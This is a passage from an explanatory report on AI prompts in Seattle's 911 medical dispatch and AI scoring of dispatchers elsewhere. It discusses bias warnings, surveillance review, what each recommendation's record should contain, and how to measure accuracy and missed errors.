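A city technology officer warned the department in 2019 that AI could introduce bias based on accent, disability or race, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026). The warning became public in November. She had also recommended a plan for sharing details with the public, but the department apparently did little about her recommendations, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). Experts now want the department to suspend the prompts until it has completed a public evaluation. NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI now used*, a summary partly written by AI, adds that the mayor's office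 has promised an update in early 2027 on all the city's uses of AI.

The speech recognition errors described earlier make bias in the prompts plausible, though the warning doesn't prove it. The department could test for bias by comparing wrong transfers among callers with different languages or accents. The case for a pause depends on how many callers the prompts wrongly divert and how many ambulances they free for others, and nobody has published either number.

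Seattle could have raised these questions through its existing surveillance ordinance, which requires a review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. The city auditor reviewed the fire department's ordinary dispatch software in *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia, 2022). The department also submitted a draft impact report and scheduled four public meetings for a proposal to buy up to three drones (Seattle Fire Department, *Seattle Fire proposes new technology for fire, medical and rescue responses*, 2026). The AI that analyses every medical call had no such review. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer at the University of Washington, told Beekman that he didn't see how it could avoid one.

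The city also has an AI policy. The Urbanist reports that the policy requires employees to complete a racial equity toolkit, a structured check for unequal effects, before they use AI in a new way. Prompts for more serious calls would seem to qualify as a new use.

### The record each recommendation should leave

Seattle could answer most of these questions if it had one complete record for every eligible call. The table shows what such a record might contain for an invented call in which the software recommends the nurse line.

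| Field | Example | What it allows a centre to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Input times | Caller's words up to 14:02:41, received at 14:02:43 | Data age |
| Model version | Version 3.2, threshold 0.60 | Drift, and differences between versions |
| Output | "Nurse line", score 0.71, at 14:02:45 | Coverage and computing delay; with the outcome, accuracy and calibration |
| What the screen showed | Prompt with two highlighted words, at 14:02:46 | Display delay; with some prompts hidden at random, their effect |
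| Human decision | Sent ambulance, at 14:03:10 | Compliance and review time |
| Reason | "Short of breath" | Common causes of overrides |
| Outcome | Crew found low blood oxygen and took the patient to hospital | With the decision, right advice accepted and wrong advice rejected |

Suppose the software prompts dispatchers to transfer 600 callers in a month, and they transfer 450 and send ambulances to the other 150. If the centre has recorded only prompts and decisions, it can calculate 75% compliance and little else. It would learn far more if it had also recorded what happened to the callers.

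| | Nurse line was suitable | Caller needed an ambulance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred | 405 | 45 | 450 |
| Ambulance sent | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Total | 465 | 135 | 600 |

The prompts were right for 465 of the 600 callers, or 77.5%. Dispatchers rejected 90 of the 135 wrong prompts, or 67%, and transferred 45 people who needed an ambulance.

The centre also needs records of calls that did not trigger an alert. If the software logs only its alerts, the emergencies it missed are not recorded and nobody can calculate its sensitivity. When the software produces no advice, the output field should give the cause, such as an unsupported language or a server fault.

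The record needs a separate field for what the screen showed, because a model's output may never reach the dispatcher, as with the hidden alerts in Copenhagen. The decision field should distinguish between dismissing a prompt and not responding to it, because a dispatcher who didn't respond may not have noticed the prompt, and the two problems need different remedies.

Dated records of versions and displays can also settle disputes about what was in use. Lombard told Beekman that the department used Corti's AI only to check completed calls until December 2023. Corti's chief executive has written that AI has provided "real-time, data-driven support" in cities like Seattle since 2019. A log of what dispatchers saw each day would show which account is right.

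Of all the fields, reasons take dispatchers the most time to record. For the 150 overrides a month in the example, choosing a reason from a list would take 12.5 minutes in total at 5 seconds each, while typing one would take 2.5 hours at a minute each. Dispatchers should also be able to add the reason after the call. If they have to give reasons only when they reject a prompt, accepting becomes the easier choice, so the centre should also ask for reasons in a random sample of acceptances.

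Outcome data arrives last, and another organisation often holds it. In Seattle, for example, AMR holds the information about nurse-ordered ambulances. Before a city diverts any callers to a contractor, their contract should require the contractor to return outcome data. Corrections should appear as new entries with their own timestamps, so that an investigator can still see what the dispatcher knew at the time.

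The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for this purpose. The Seattle Times reported on the prompts 30 months after they began. By then, a centre that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the first two years. Keeping health data longer increases the harm from a leak, which is a reason to follow CISA's advice on encryption and restricted access. A centre could also separate names from the long-term record and publish only monthly totals.

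### When AI scores the dispatchers

AI can also help check calls afterwards. Long Beach plans to have it score every call instead of the 2% that national standards recommend. Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Infusing AI Into 911 Emergency Calls* describes a similar plan using the same product. Trainers in Milwaukee used to pick calls at random. The software will check whether call-takers followed their training, including by asking questions in the right order.

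Using AI to flag calls for review could help supervisors find many more serious mistakes. Suppose 1% of Long Beach's 600,000 calls, or 6,000, contain a serious mistake. A random 2% sample, or 12,000 calls, would include about 120 of them. If the AI flags 80% of the calls with serious mistakes and 3% of the others, it will flag 22,620 calls, of which 4,800 contain serious mistakes. Supervisors who reviewed 12,000 of the flagged calls would find about 2,500.

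Buono reports that supervisors in Long Beach who used to assess calls will now review the ones that the program flags. If they review no others, they will not see the 1,200 mistakes that the AI missed in this example. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged calls would contain only about two of these mistakes, so the centre should review several thousand unflagged calls a year, with the AI's score hidden from the reviewer, to estimate how many mistakes the AI misses.

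The scores can also be unfair to staff. The Long Beach software will rate dispatchers' professionalism, tone, follow-up questions and judgement, and the scores will count in their evaluations. A reviewer can easily check whether a dispatcher asked a follow-up question, but two experienced supervisors may disagree about whether the dispatcher showed good judgement. The Nashville training system agreed with experts about 95% of the time. If a scoring tool matched experts that often on each of ten items per call, and its errors were independent, about 40% of calls would have at least one score that an expert would change. Dispatchers should therefore be able to challenge a score and have a person listen to the recording.

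In Europe, software that evaluates workers is also high-risk, under point 4(b) of Annex III. The Act bans AI that infers workers' emotions from their voices, except for medical or safety reasons, so a European centre would have to examine any score for "tone" closely. CISA reports that supervisors in North Central Texas were testing a program to flag call-takers who had handled several tragic calls. The exception might cover similar software in Europe.

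Scoring can also interfere with human review. Emily Brice, who helps to run a health-law charity in Washington state, told Beekman that incentives to agree with the AI could erode dispatchers' independence. Even if a centre never punishes anyone for ignoring a prompt, its scoring software might deduct marks when a dispatcher does not transfer a caller whom the model classifies as suitable for the nurse line. Nobody has reported this in Seattle, but Corti has supplied both the live prompts and the quality checks there. If both use the same speech recogniser, the same transcription error may affect both, and the quality check will then confirm the mistaken prompt.
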